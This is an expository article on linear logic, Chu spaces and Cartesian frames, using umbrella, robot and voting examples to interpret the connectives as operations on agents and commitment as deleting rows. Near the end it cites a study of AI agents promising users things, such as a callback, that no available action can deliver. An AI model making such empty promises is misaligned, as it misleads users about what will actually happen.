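# Linear logic and agent commitment: what the logic of resources says about giving up options

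## Agents as matrices, and linear logic in brief

Linear logic is a formal logic in which a proof must use each of its assumptions exactly once. The logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced it in 1987, and computer scientists have used it to reason about resources that run out, such as computer memory. A Cartesian frame models an agent and its environment as a matrix. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible environments, and each entry is the outcome of one option in one environment. Scott Garrabrant introduced these frames in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

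A Cartesian frame is a Chu space, and Chu spaces are a standard model of linear logic. Ways of joining two formulas in the logic correspond to ways of joining two agents. An agent that commits itself, say by signing a contract, removes rows from its table. Linear logic strictly tracks what is still available, so it seems a natural tool for studying commitment, though whether it is one depends on how the tables and the logic work.

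### Frames and the maps between them

Suppose a person decides whether to carry an umbrella before knowing the weather. The person has two options, u (umbrella) and n (no umbrella), and there are two environments, r (rain) and s (sun). Each pairing of an option with an environment gives one of four possible worlds. For example, ur is the world in which the person has an umbrella and it rains.

| | r | s |
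|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of environments, and the dot is a function that takes an option a and an environment e to a world a·e in W. In the example, A is {u, n}, E is {r, s}, and u·r = ur. The sets may be infinite, and the environment may include the choices of other agents.

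Decision theorists have long drawn such tables. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice, the rows are taking one box or taking two, and the columns are whether the opaque box has money in it. A frame omits the probabilities over the columns that a decision theorist would add next, and its entries can be utilities but need not be. It records what an agent could do but doesn't specify what it should or will do. The word "Cartesian" marks the underlying assumption that the agent is formally separate from its environment and chooses freely among the rows.

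A row need not be a single bodily action. If the person can look out of the window first, the table grows to four rows, because two conditional policies join the original options:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only if it is sunny** | nr | us |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately gives all four rows equal status. We could describe the last two as combinations of the first two, but we could just as well start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and treat always carrying an umbrella as the complicated policy.

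What turns a collection of tables into a mathematical theory is a notion of map between them. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions. One function, g, sends each option of C forward to an option of D. The other, h, sends each environment of D backward to an environment of C. The pair has to satisfy

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f, for every option a in A and every environment f in F.

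An option from C and an environment from D belong to different tables, so neither table has an entry for the pair. One can carry the environment back to C and look up the entry there, or carry the option forward to D and look up the entry there. The equation requires both lookups to give the same world.

There is a morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row one, in which g sends u to u and n to n, and h sends each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because g would have to send "umbrella only if it rains" to either u or n. If g sent it to u, the sunny column of the small table would require the world us, which that policy never produces. If g sent it to n, the rainy column would require nr, which the policy never produces either.

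The equation implies that every world g(a) can lead to in D is one that a can lead to in C, so whatever a guarantees in C, g(a) guarantees in D. Roughly, a morphism from C to D means that D's agent is at least as well placed as C's. D's agent can be better placed because it has more rows, as in the example, or because it faces fewer columns. For instance, there is a morphism from the two-row table to the same table without its sunny column.

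Every frame C also has a dual, C∗, which is the same table transposed, so the environments become the rows and the agent's options become the columns. In the dual of the umbrella frame, the weather takes the agent's role and the person is part of the environment. Transposing twice gives back the original frame. Swapping g and h turns a morphism from C to D into a morphism from D∗ to C∗. Apart from the names, nothing in the definition of a frame distinguishes the agent from the environment, because the definition doesn't include wants, which only agents usually seem to have.

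The last definition deals with duplicate rows and columns. Suppose the person can carry the umbrella in the left hand or the right, and W does not distinguish the two. The table then has two identical rows, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as one option. They treat identical columns the same way. Merging all the duplicates in a frame gives its biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic, meaning that some morphism between the collapses pairs off both the rows and the columns one to one. Garrabrant and colleagues mostly treat equivalent frames as the same frame.

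Whether two options are duplicates depends on how finely W divides the world. In an example from the same paper, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the snack it gets depends on what is in the house.

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **do not ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

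No two columns match. Now replace each snack by how much the agent enjoys it, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The first two columns become identical, and so do the last two, and the table collapses:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask** | 2 | 3 |
| **do not ask** | 2 | 2 |

By this standard, a person who swears never to carry the umbrella in the left hand has given up nothing, because another row with the same entries remains. If W also recorded which hand held the umbrella, the same oath would remove a real option.

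### Linear logic

Logicians write Γ ⊢ B for the statement that B follows from the list of assumptions Γ. Ordinary logic includes two rules about such lists that are so natural that many textbooks never state them:

- **Contraction:** from Γ, A, A ⊢ B, conclude Γ, A ⊢ B. Two copies of an assumption are no better than one.
- **Weakening:** from Γ ⊢ B, conclude Γ, A ⊢ B. An extra assumption does no harm.

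Both are harmless when the assumptions are truths. A theorem is still a theorem after someone has used it, and nobody is obliged to use it at all. They go wrong with a purchase. Suppose a dollar buys a coffee:

dollar ⊢ coffee

It is also trivially the case that dollar ⊢ dollar. Putting the two together gives

dollar, dollar ⊢ dollar and coffee

which is correct: someone with two dollars can have a coffee and a dollar left over. Contraction would now strike out one of the assumptions and leave "dollar ⊢ dollar and coffee", so that a single dollar buys the coffee and also stays in the pocket. Weakening fails in the opposite way. It leads from "dollar ⊢ coffee" to "dollar, dollar ⊢ coffee", in which two dollars have gone and there is one coffee to show for them.

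Girard removed both rules, weakening and contraction. Intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive proof, allows at most one formula to the right of the ⊢ sign, so contraction cannot operate there, and Girard traced the logic's constructive character to this restriction. The natural next step was to forbid contraction on the left as well, along with weakening. The order of assumptions still does not matter.

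Without the two rules, "and" splits into two connectives. The rule for proving "A and B" can be written in two ways, which are interchangeable in ordinary logic but not in linear logic. The rule for ⊗ (tensor) splits the available assumptions between the proofs of A and B, while the rule for & (with) lets both proofs use the same assumptions. The table gives these rules and those for "or" (⊕, plus) and implication (⊸, often read "lollipop").

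| Connective | How to prove it |
|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | from Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ B, conclude Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B |
| A & B | from Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B, conclude Γ ⊢ A & B |
| A ⊕ B | from Γ ⊢ A, or else from Γ ⊢ B, conclude Γ ⊢ A ⊕ B |
| A ⊸ B | from Γ, A ⊢ B, conclude Γ ⊢ A ⊸ B |

Philip Wadler's *A taste of linear logic* (1993) explains these rules using a pizzeria and a bakery. The version here replaces his zlotys with dollars and his pizza with coffee. A dollar buys a coffee, and a dollar also buys a bun. The tensor rule combines the two purchases and adds their costs: dollar, dollar ⊢ coffee ⊗ bun. The rule for & doesn't add the costs, since both proofs start from the same dollar: dollar ⊢ coffee & bun. The buyer can choose either item, but not both. The rule for ⊕ gives dollar ⊢ coffee ⊕ bun from either purchase alone, and the proof already determines which item the buyer gets. If the bakery closes, coffee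 ⊕ bun is still provable from a dollar, but coffee & bun is not.

These formulas also differ when used as assumptions. Someone who holds A & B picks one of the two. Someone who holds A ⊗ B has both and must use both. Someone who holds A ⊕ B has one of the two but cannot choose which, and so needs a proof of the conclusion from each. A & B therefore proves A ⊕ B in two ways, one for each pick, but A ⊕ B does not prove A & B. Neither A ⊗ B nor A & B proves the other.

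Restoring the structural rules makes the two conjunctions merge again. Given proofs of A and of B from the same Γ, the tensor rule yields a conclusion from Γ, Γ, and contraction reduces those premises to Γ, as in the rule for &. Given proofs from different lists Γ and Δ, weakening extends each list to Γ, Δ, and the rule for & then gives the conjunction from the same premises as the tensor rule. Classical logic can therefore have a single "and" only because it has contraction and weakening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* says that one could reconstruct the core of linear logic from this observation.

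Girard adds one qualification to "exactly once". The formula A ⊸ A ⊗ A has no proof, since it would turn one dollar into two, but A ⊸ A & A does. An assumption may appear in both branches of a proof of A & A, because whoever uses the result will take only one branch. So linear logic allows the same dollar to appear in two plans, as long as the owner carries out only one of them.

Negation in linear logic works like transposition. Every formula A has a dual, which logicians usually write with a raised ⊥ and which appears here as A∗, to match the notation for frames. Taking the dual twice gives A back. In the full system a sequent can have several formulas on the right as well as on the left, and a formula that crosses the ⊢ sign turns into its dual. The connectives then fall into pairs that obey the laws De Morgan stated for ordinary "and" and "or":

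- (A ⊗ B)∗ = A∗ ⅋ B∗
- (A & B)∗ = A∗ ⊕ B∗

The connective ⅋ (par) is the hardest to put into words. Girard calls it the most hidden connective and reports that it was discovered purely formally, as the dual of tensor. Its rule is that from Γ ⊢ A, B we can conclude Γ ⊢ A ⅋ B. Par therefore stands for the comma on the right of the ⊢ sign, just as tensor stands for the comma on the left. Par also gives us implication, since A ⊸ B is the same formula as A∗ ⅋ B. The uncontroversial statement A ⊸ A is therefore A∗ ⅋ A, a kind of "not A or A".

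Each of the four connectives has a unit, a formula that makes no difference when combined with another, like zero in addition.

| Connective | Unit | How the unit behaves |
|---|---|---|
| ⊗ | 1 | provable from no assumptions at all |
| ⅋ | ⊥ | the dual of 1; adding it on the right changes nothing |
| & | ⊤ | provable from any assumptions whatever |
| ⊕ | 0 | the dual of ⊤; anything follows from it |

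In ordinary logic, 1 and ⊤ both mean "true". They differ in linear logic because any assumptions prove ⊤, even if some would otherwise go unused, whereas a proof of 1 must use up every assumption.

A logic in which no assumption can be reused is too weak for ordinary mathematics. Girard explains that no translation could get around this, because without contraction a proof can only shrink as its detours are removed, whereas ordinary proofs often grow. Linear logic therefore adds a marker, ! (read "of course" or "bang"), that allows contraction and weakening only for the formulas that carry it. An assumption !A lets one use A any number of times, including none. If a proof of A rests entirely on assumptions marked with !, then it also proves !A. For example, someone with unlimited dollars can have unlimited coffee. The dual marker, ?, allows contraction and weakening on the right of the ⊢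 sign. Ordinary implication can be written as !A ⊸ B, which means that A may be used as often as needed to obtain B.

Logicians call ! and ? the exponentials, ⊗ and ⅋ the multiplicatives, and & and ⊕ the additives. The names come from a law like the rule for powers in arithmetic: !(A & B) is equivalent to !A ⊗ !B. Wadler illustrates this law with two airlines. One has a single steward, who comes as often as a passenger calls and offers tea or coffee each time. The other has two stewards, one for each drink, and each comes as often as the passenger calls. The passenger has no reason to prefer either airline. According to *linear logic* on nLab, an online reference work on category theory, if every formula had the privileges of !, the additives and multiplicatives would coincide and the system would turn back into classical logic.

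### From Chu to Garrabrant

The mathematics of frames is older than linear logic. Barr's *The Chu Construction* traces it to George Mackey's 1945 work on vector spaces. Mackey paired a space with a set of functionals, which are functions that assign a number to each point of the space. A point and a functional together produce a number, much as an option and an environment together produce a world.

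Michael Barr, a category theorist at McGill University, came across these pairs in the 1970s while looking for examples of what Barr named ∗-autonomous categories. A category is a collection of objects with morphisms between them. A ∗-autonomous category also has a tensor for combining two objects, an object A ⊸ B that represents the morphisms from A to B, and a dual A∗ for each object such that the dual of the dual is the original. Barr had only a handful of examples, nearly all of them laborious to construct, and the pairs offered a way to make more. Barr guessed half of the definition of A ⊸ B, derived the other half from the duality requirement, and was somewhat surprised that the definition worked. Barr's student Po-Hsiang Chu checked the details for a master's project, and the results appeared as an appendix to Barr's 1979 book. Barr says this took the number of known examples from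 six to infinity, but almost everyone, including Barr, then forgot about the construction.

For tables, the definition that Barr guessed at takes the morphisms from C to D as the rows of C ⊸ D. The columns are the pairs (a, f), where a is an option of C and f is an environment of D. The entry for a morphism (g, h) and a pair (a, f) is a·h(f), which equals g(a)⋆f by the condition on morphisms.

Girard's logic appeared in 1987, and that summer Barr brought him a copy of the 1979 book at a conference in Boulder, Colorado. *Preface* (de Paiva and Pratt, 2006) lists four speakers at the meeting, including Barr and Valeria de Paiva, who all used ∗-autonomous categories to model linear logic. To model a logic this way is to interpret each formula as an object and each proof of A ⊢ B as a morphism from A to B. Tensor, par, implication and negation have counterparts in any ∗-autonomous category. The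 additives also need sums and products, which tables have. The exponentials are harder to model. *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic* (Barr, 1999) points out that a model of the full logic needs an extra operation to interpret !, and shows that Chu's construction can supply one in many cases.

Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, simplified the construction to use plain sets. Each of their objects, which they called games, consists of a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an evaluation bracket that gives the result when a strategy meets a co-strategy. These games are the same structures as Cartesian frames. Lafont and Streicher found that games can interpret every connective of propositional linear logic, including the exponentials. De Paiva and Pratt note that the paper was also the first to relate linear logic to games. A large literature on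 games and programming languages followed.

The name "Chu space" is associated with Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford who spent much of the 1990s showing how many things these tables can represent. Pratt and Vineet Gupta used them to model concurrent computer processes, with events as rows and states as columns. In 1995 Pratt proposed them as an answer to Descartes' question of how body and mind interact. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman arrived at the same tables independently in 1997 as part of a theory of information, with tokens and types in place of rows and columns. In *The notion of Chu space*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Pratt calls linear logic "the natural logic of Chu spaces".

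For part of linear logic, there is a theorem that proofs match suitably uniform morphisms exactly. Every proof yields a morphism, but it does not follow that every morphism comes from a proof, even among morphisms that exist for all tables in some uniform way. Pratt found a case where this converse fails on one natural reading of "uniform". *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* (Devarajan, Hughes, Plotkin and colleagues, 1999) proves that it holds on a stricter reading, but only for the multiplicatives. An attempt in 2000 to extend the result to the additives stalled because nobody then had a satisfactory account of when two proofs containing additives are the same. The exact match between proofs and morphisms therefore leaves out ⊕ and &, the connectives that express a choice between alternatives, and it is hard to discuss commitment without them.

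Garrabrant's 2020 posts gave the tables another reading, in which the rows are agents and the columns are environments. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes frames as "exactly Chu spaces" and justifies the new name by this interpretation, which also directs attention to different mathematical questions. The post describes the operations on frames as very directly analogous to those of linear logic. But the same operations fit events and states, tokens and types, and strategies and co-strategies equally well, so the fact that they apply to agents is not by itself evidence that they capture anything specific to agency.

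The logician de Paiva noticed the posts early. In *Dialectica Categories as Matrices* (2021), de Paiva retells the umbrella example and notes that Pratt had argued for years that the matrices are a good model of linear logic, and that Garrabrant was now using them to formalise a community of agents. De Paiva's own dialectica categories have almost the same objects, but W is ordered and the condition on morphisms is an inequality instead of an equation. De Paiva had long wanted a model of reasoning agents and judged that this was not yet one, but that it might eventually connect to research on multi-agent systems.

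The 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues presents frames to philosophers. Its main text defines commitment, subagents and teams directly on the tables, without sums or tensors. Linear logic comes up only at the end, among the suggestions for further work. The three authors call the connection deep, since operations on frames correspond precisely to those of the logic, and leave open whether it "could prove fruitful" for the study of frames.

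## The view that the connectives describe agents

Decision theorists usually take an agent's options as given and ask which is best. Garrabrant and colleagues study the options themselves, including how they change when agents combine. For example, if we know what each of two agents can do separately, we can ask what someone could do who is able to take over either of them, or both. On Garrabrant's reading, each connective of linear logic corresponds to an answer to a version of this question.

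*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the seventh post in Garrabrant's series, illustrates three of the connectives with a mining robot and a drilling robot. Both normally run by themselves, but an AI supervisor can override them. Under ⊕, the supervisor chooses which robot to take over and then chooses that robot's action. Under &, something in the supervisor's environment, such as its human operator, chooses the robot, and the supervisor then chooses the action. In both cases the other robot keeps running by itself. Under ⊗, the supervisor controls both robots at once.

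These descriptions are easy to follow without the mathematics, which counts in their favour. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the series in the Alignment Newsletter, tests foundational theories by asking whether their main results can be explained without esoteric notation. Shah skipped most of the proofs and could still work out convincing arguments for many of the theorems. But the value of the descriptions depends on how well they match the formulas.

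### Steering one robot or the other

Suppose the mining robot can dig in shaft 1 or shaft 2, and only one contains ore. Call its frame C = (A, E, ·).

| | ore in 1 | ore in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **shaft 1** | ore | nothing |
| **shaft 2** | nothing | ore |

The drilling robot can drill fast or slowly, through rock that may be soft or hard. Call its frame D = (B, F, ⋆).

| | soft | hard |
|---|---|---|
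| **fast** | hole by noon | broken drill |
| **slow** | hole by night | hole by night |

To keep the tables small, let W record only what the steered robot achieves. The sum of the two frames is

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄),

where A ⊔ B contains all the options of both frames, kept apart even if some share a name, and E × F contains every pair of an environment from C and an environment from D. An option looks up its own half of the pair: a⋄(e, f) is a·e for an option a of C, and b⋄(e, f) is b⋆f for an option b of D.

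| | 1, soft | 1, hard | 2, soft | 2, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shaft 1** | ore | ore | nothing | nothing |
| **shaft 2** | nothing | nothing | ore | ore |
| **fast** | hole by noon | broken drill | hole by noon | broken drill |
| **slow** | hole by night | hole by night | hole by night | hole by night |

The supervisor has four options because choosing a robot and choosing its action amount to a single choice of row. Each column has to specify both where the ore is and how hard the rock is, since the supervisor might steer either robot.

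The product reverses the two constructions:

C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄),

where (a, b)⋄e is a·e for an environment e of C, and (a, b)⋄f is b⋆f for an environment f of D.

| | ore in 1 | ore in 2 | soft | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, fast** | ore | nothing | hole by noon | broken drill |
| **1, slow** | ore | nothing | hole by night | hole by night |
| **2, fast** | nothing | ore | hole by noon | broken drill |
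| **2, slow** | nothing | ore | hole by night | hole by night |

Each column now includes the operator's decision. The supervisor has the mining robot in the first two columns and the drilling robot in the last two. Each row is a plan for both cases, only half of which is ever used. As Shah points out, this agent is more tightly constrained, because it must be able to handle whichever case the environment presents.

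The four-row umbrella table is also a product. In slides for a talk in October 2020, Garrabrant builds it from a frame whose only column is rain and a frame whose only column is sun. The weather determines which frame applies, and the agent has a plan for each, such as "umbrella only if it rains". The sum of the same two frames has four rows and a single column, with entries ur, nr, us and ns, so its agent chooses the weather as well as whether to take the umbrella.

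In the bakery example, the agent corresponds to the shop rather than the customer. A customer who holds coffee & bun picks one of the two, so the shop must be ready to serve either. Likewise, the agent of C & D has no say in which frame it gets, so the supervisor under & must be ready to steer either robot. In a model of the logic, a proof of C from no assumptions is a morphism from the unit 1 to C. As a frame, 1 has one option and an environment for each world in W. A morphism from 1 to C sends that option to some row of C, and the equation for morphisms fixes everything else, so the morphisms from 1 to C are the rows of C. The agent is therefore in the prover's position, which in the bakery is the shop's.

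### Morphisms as comparisons of strength

If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent is at least as well placed as C's, because it can copy any option a of C's agent by playing g(a). Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument.

A morphism from the mining frame C to C ⊕ D sends each mining option to itself and each pair (e, f) back to e. The supervisor can therefore copy the mining robot and, by a similar morphism, the drilling robot. Any other agent that can copy both robots can also copy the supervisor, so C ⊕ D describes the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both. C & D describes the strongest agent that is no stronger than either. The mining robot can copy this agent by following the mining half of the agent's plan, and any frame whose agent both robots can copy has a morphism to C & D. In category theory, these facts make ⊕ the coproduct and & the product,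 so once we accept morphisms as the right comparison of strength, both connectives are determined up to isomorphism.

It is less clear whether morphisms are the right comparison. A second mining robot might have a better site, where both shafts are sure to contain ore. After merging duplicate rows, its frame has one row, one column and the single entry "ore". This robot can guarantee ore, while the first can guarantee only that it will find either ore or nothing. Yet there is no morphism from the first frame to the second. The function h would have to send the second robot's only environment to one in which both of the first robot's options yield ore, and the first robot has no such environment. So one agent can be better placed than another by any ordinary standard even when there is no morphism from the other's frame to its own.

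The comparison can also fail to separate agents that differ. In this frame, a deal goes through only if both sides accept:

| | other side refuses | other side accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **refuse** | no deal | no deal |
| **accept** | no deal | deal |

A smaller frame has "no deal" as its only entry. Its agent can copy the agent of the large frame, because h can send its only environment to "other side refuses", where both options lead to no deal. The agent of the large frame can copy the agent of the small one by refusing. Each agent therefore counts as at least as strong as the other, although only one of them could ever end up with a deal. Garrabrant, who uses an example of this form, concludes that "stronger" combined two ideas: having more options, and facing an environment with fewer ways of obstructing the agent. The two often go together, but here the large frame has the advantage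 in options and the small one in environment. Shah likewise calls the agent at the start of a morphism weaker only "in a sense", with several caveats.

### Duality of choice and uncertainty

The sum and product are duals: C & D = (C∗ ⊕ D∗)∗. To form a product, one can transpose both tables, take the sum and transpose the result. In the robot example, the supervisor has a product exactly when its environment has a sum, because in that case the operator picks between the robots.

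Garrabrant also interprets this symmetry philosophically. The rows are things the agent could do. The columns, according to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, can represent the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". Transposition therefore swaps the "could" of choice, as in "I could drill fast", with the "could" of uncertainty, as in "the rock could be hard". If one adds probabilities, it also swaps a mixed strategy (an agent's decision to randomise among its options) with a probabilistic belief about the environment.

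The mathematics of the swap is trivial, but Garrabrant accepts that its meaning may be strange, because "possible" may not mean the same thing for rows and columns. An option is possible in the sense that the agent is free to take it. No one is free to choose the rock's hardness, so hard rock may be possible only in the sense that the supervisor doesn't know what the rock is like. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a related oddity, which is that filling the table with pairs of utilities makes it look exactly like a two-player game but gives the environment a utility function.

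Shah observes that every notion defined for agents has a counterpart for environments, though the counterpart may lack a good philosophical interpretation. Shah's first example of a frame is deliberately unnatural. The agent is the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment is the ice sheets, which may or may not melt. The definitions still apply, so we can't tell from a frame whether its rows are choices in any serious sense. Whoever draws the table has to decide that beforehand. The symmetry is most natural when there are agents on both sides. The operator's decision is a choice for the operator and an uncertainty for the supervisor, and transposing the table switches between their points of view.

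### Tensor and the three voters

The tensor's formula is harder to guess. Let C = (A, E, ·) be Alice's frame and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Bob's. If they act as a team, an option for the team is a pair (a, b), where Alice does a and Bob does b.

The team's environments are less obvious. Bob is part of Alice's environment, so an environment in E already covers whatever Bob does. To move Bob into the agent, we have to split each such environment into Bob's choice and everything else. Everything else then becomes a function h from B to E, which gives the environment that Alice faces for each thing Bob might do. We could equally have started from Bob, in which case everything else is a function g from A to F. Both descriptions must give the same world, whatever Alice and Bob do:

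a·h(b) = b⋆g(a), for every a in A and every b in B.

This is precisely the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to D∗. Writing hom(C, D∗) for the set of those morphisms, we get

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D∗), ⋄), where (a, b)⋄(g, h) = a·h(b) = b⋆g(a).

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* tests the formula on a vote. Jack, Kate and Luke vote simultaneously for or against having a party, and each world is the list of people who vote for it. For example, JL is the world in which Jack and Luke vote for the party and Kate votes against. In Jack's frame, each column shows who else votes for it:

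| Jack | nobody | K | L | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| **against** | nobody | K | L | KL |

Kate's frame has the same form:

| Kate | nobody | J | L | JL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **for** | K | JK | KL | JKL |
| **against** | nobody | J | L | JL |

An environment for the team of Jack and Kate is a pair of functions. The function g sends each of Jack's two votes to one of Kate's four columns, and the function h sends each of Kate's two votes to one of Jack's four columns. Each function can be chosen in 16 ways, which gives 256 pairs, and we need those that satisfy the equation.

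Every world in the row of Jack's table for his vote in favour contains a J, so g must send that vote to a column of Kate's table in which every world contains a J. The only such columns are J and JL.

Suppose g sends Jack's vote for the party to column J. The world is then JK if Kate votes for the party and J if she votes against it. In the top row of Jack's table, JK is under K and J is under "nobody", so h must send Kate's vote for the party to K and her vote against it to "nobody". If Jack votes against and Kate votes for, Jack's table gives the world K. Kate's table gives K only in the column "nobody", so g must send Jack's vote against the party to "nobody". This determines both g and h, and the two tables also agree when both vote against.

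If g instead sends Jack's vote in favour to column JL, the same reasoning gives the same pair with an L added everywhere. So only two of the 256 pairs are morphisms, and the team's frame has two columns:

| Jack and Kate | first morphism | second morphism |
|---|---|---|
| **both for** | JK | JKL |
| **only Jack for** | J | JL |
| **only Kate for** | K | KL |
| **both against** | nobody | L |

The first morphism is the environment in which Luke votes against the party, and the second is the one in which he votes for it. The table is Luke's frame transposed, so C_J ⊗ C_K ≅ C_L∗, where ≅ means that the frames are isomorphic. This is correct because Luke's environment consists of Jack and Kate.

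The example is probably the best evidence for reading the connectives as operations on agents. The definition of ⊗ comes from Barr's construction in the 1970s, which had nothing to do with teams, yet here it yields the third voter just by requiring that the other two voters' tables agree. The result is tidy partly because W records every vote. With coarser worlds it can be less so, and Garrabrant notes that ⊕ and ⊗ sometimes produce more environments than one would expect.

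The algebraic laws for ⊗ also make sense as claims about teams. The order and grouping of the members do not matter. Teaming up with 1, an onlooker with a single option, changes nothing. Tensor also distributes over ⊕:

(C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D ≅ (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D).

Suppose a supervisor always steers a truck and also picks one of two robots to steer. This law lets us equally describe the supervisor as picking one of two teams, each made up of the truck and one robot.

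However, a team has no possible environment if one member can ensure what the other can prevent. An agent ensures a set of worlds S if one of its options always leads to a world in S, and prevents S if one of its options never does. Suppose Alice can ensure S by playing a, and Bob can prevent S by playing b. Then no pair (g, h) can satisfy the equation, since a·h(b) is in S and b⋆g(a) is not, so the team's frame has rows but no columns. Garrabrant takes this to mean that ⊗ is only for agents that do not overlap. If the frames of both robots include control of the same winch, the team could raise and lower the load at once, and no environment is compatible with that.

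### Implication as a missing member

In Barr's definition of C ⊸ D, the rows are the morphisms from C to D and the columns are the pairs in A × F. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes C ⊸ D as D "with a C-shaped hole in it" and gives the example of a football team with one player removed. A morphism from C to D is a way for C's agent to fill the role of D's agent, so the options of C ⊸ D are the ways the rest of the team can receive the missing player. Its environment must supply both the player and the conditions a football team normally faces.

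We can also check this reading with the voters. An equivalent formula for implication is C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D∗)∗. Let C be Jack's frame, C_J, and let D be the team of Jack and Kate, which is C_L∗. Then C ⊸ D, the team with a hole the shape of Jack, is (C_J ⊗ C_L)∗. By the same calculation as before, the team of Jack and Luke is the dual of Kate's frame, so the result is Kate's frame, which is what should be left when we remove Jack from the team of Jack and Kate.

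A second case is the unit ⊥, a frame with one environment and an option for each world, so its agent decides everything. C ⊸ ⊥ is then everything with a C-shaped hole in it. This should be C's environment, and indeed C ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C∗.

One commenter on the post thought ⊸ might capture the idea of a role in an organisation, which any compatible agent could fill. But the commenter found that the operation gives a hole in one particular frame rather than a role in general, and attempts to compose roles kept ending in contradictions. Reading an implication as a commitment would be a further step, which the football example doesn't require.

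### Par and the need to cover everything

The remaining connective, par, is the dual of tensor, so it combines the environments. Each column of C ⅋ D is a pair of environments, e from C and f from D, and the options are whatever is consistent with both. Formally, each option is a morphism (g, h) from C∗ to D. Its entry in the column for e and f is g(e)⋆f, which must be the same world as h(f)·e. Garrabrant admits that ⅋ "has much less of an intuitive interpretation" than ⊗, expects to use it rarely and includes it for completeness.

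The difficulty mirrors the limit on teams, where tensor requires agents that do not overlap. That is easy to arrange because most agents we think of are small parts of a large world. Par requires agents whose environments do not overlap, so the two agents must together cover everything that happens. If anything is settled outside both of them, C ⅋ D has no options. For example, C_J ⅋ C_K has no options because Luke's vote is settled outside both Jack and Kate. One of Jack's environments has Luke voting for the party whatever Jack does, and one of Kate's has Luke voting against it whatever Kate does. An option of C_J ⅋ C_K would have to produce a single world that fits both environments, and no such world exists.

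Larger agents can pass, such as the team of Jack and Kate (C) and the team of Kate and Luke (D), which together include every voter. The environment of C is Luke and the environment of D is Jack, so C ⅋ D is the dual of the team of Luke and Jack. That dual is Kate's frame, and Kate is the one voter on both teams. Implication gives the same answer, because C ⅋ D is the same frame as C∗ ⊸ D, which is D with a hole the shape of C's environment. Removing Luke from the team of Kate and Luke leaves Kate. In this example, at least, par picks out what two agents have in common, although few pairs of agents are large enough for the question to arise.

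## Commitment and subagents on this view

An implication C ⊸ D describes a commitment in some cases, though not in general. It does when the frame C stands for a promise, because the implication then keeps the options that are sure to fulfil the promise and drops the rest. Some deletions of rows cannot be expressed this way.

### Deleting rows and columns

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. The entries record how much she likes each outcome. The seaside road has a fine view when it is sunny, but rain hides the view and makes her late.

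| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For any set B of an agent's options, Commit^B(C) is the frame C with only the rows in B. If the driver rules out the country road, B contains the other two roads and the table loses its last row. For any set F of environments, Assume^F(C) is the frame C with only the columns in F, so ruling out rain removes the first column.

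Researchers who work on software agents usually mean something else by commitment. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI agents make to users, distinguishes two older senses: an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and a relation between one agent and another. Commit^B is neither of these, and its definition doesn't include a second party, a date, or anything that would hold the agent to its word.

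B is a set of row labels, so it makes sense only for one table. The version that leads to linear logic uses a set S of outcomes instead:

- Commit^S(C) keeps the rows whose entries all lie in S.
- Assume^S(C) keeps the columns whose entries all lie in S.

For the driver, Commit^S with S = {1, 5, 7} keeps the seaside road and the highway and again gives up the country road. With S = {5, 6, 7}, Assume^S rules out rain, the only weather in which any of her options leads to a 1.

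Since S is a set of worlds, the same S can be used in every frame over W. Suppose Jack, one of the three voters, promises to vote for the party, and let S be the four worlds in which he does. Commit^S reduces Jack's frame to its top row. In the frame for the team of Jack and Kate, Commit^S keeps only the two options in which Jack votes for it. In Luke's frame, Assume^S removes the columns in which Jack votes against it.

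Because every entry in a row must lie in S, Commit^S(C) has a row exactly when the agent can ensure S. The driver cannot commit to S = {7}, because no road is sure to give her a 7, so Commit^S leaves a table without rows. Similarly, *Empty Commitments* calls a promise about the future empty if no course of action open to the agent would carry it out, as when an AI agent tells a user that a colleague will call back but has no way to pass the task to the colleague. In that agent's frame, the colleague belongs to the environment, so every row has an entry in which nobody calls.

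Assume^S can fail too. The driver cannot assume S = {1, 6, 7}, because the highway gives her a 5 in any weather, so no column is left.

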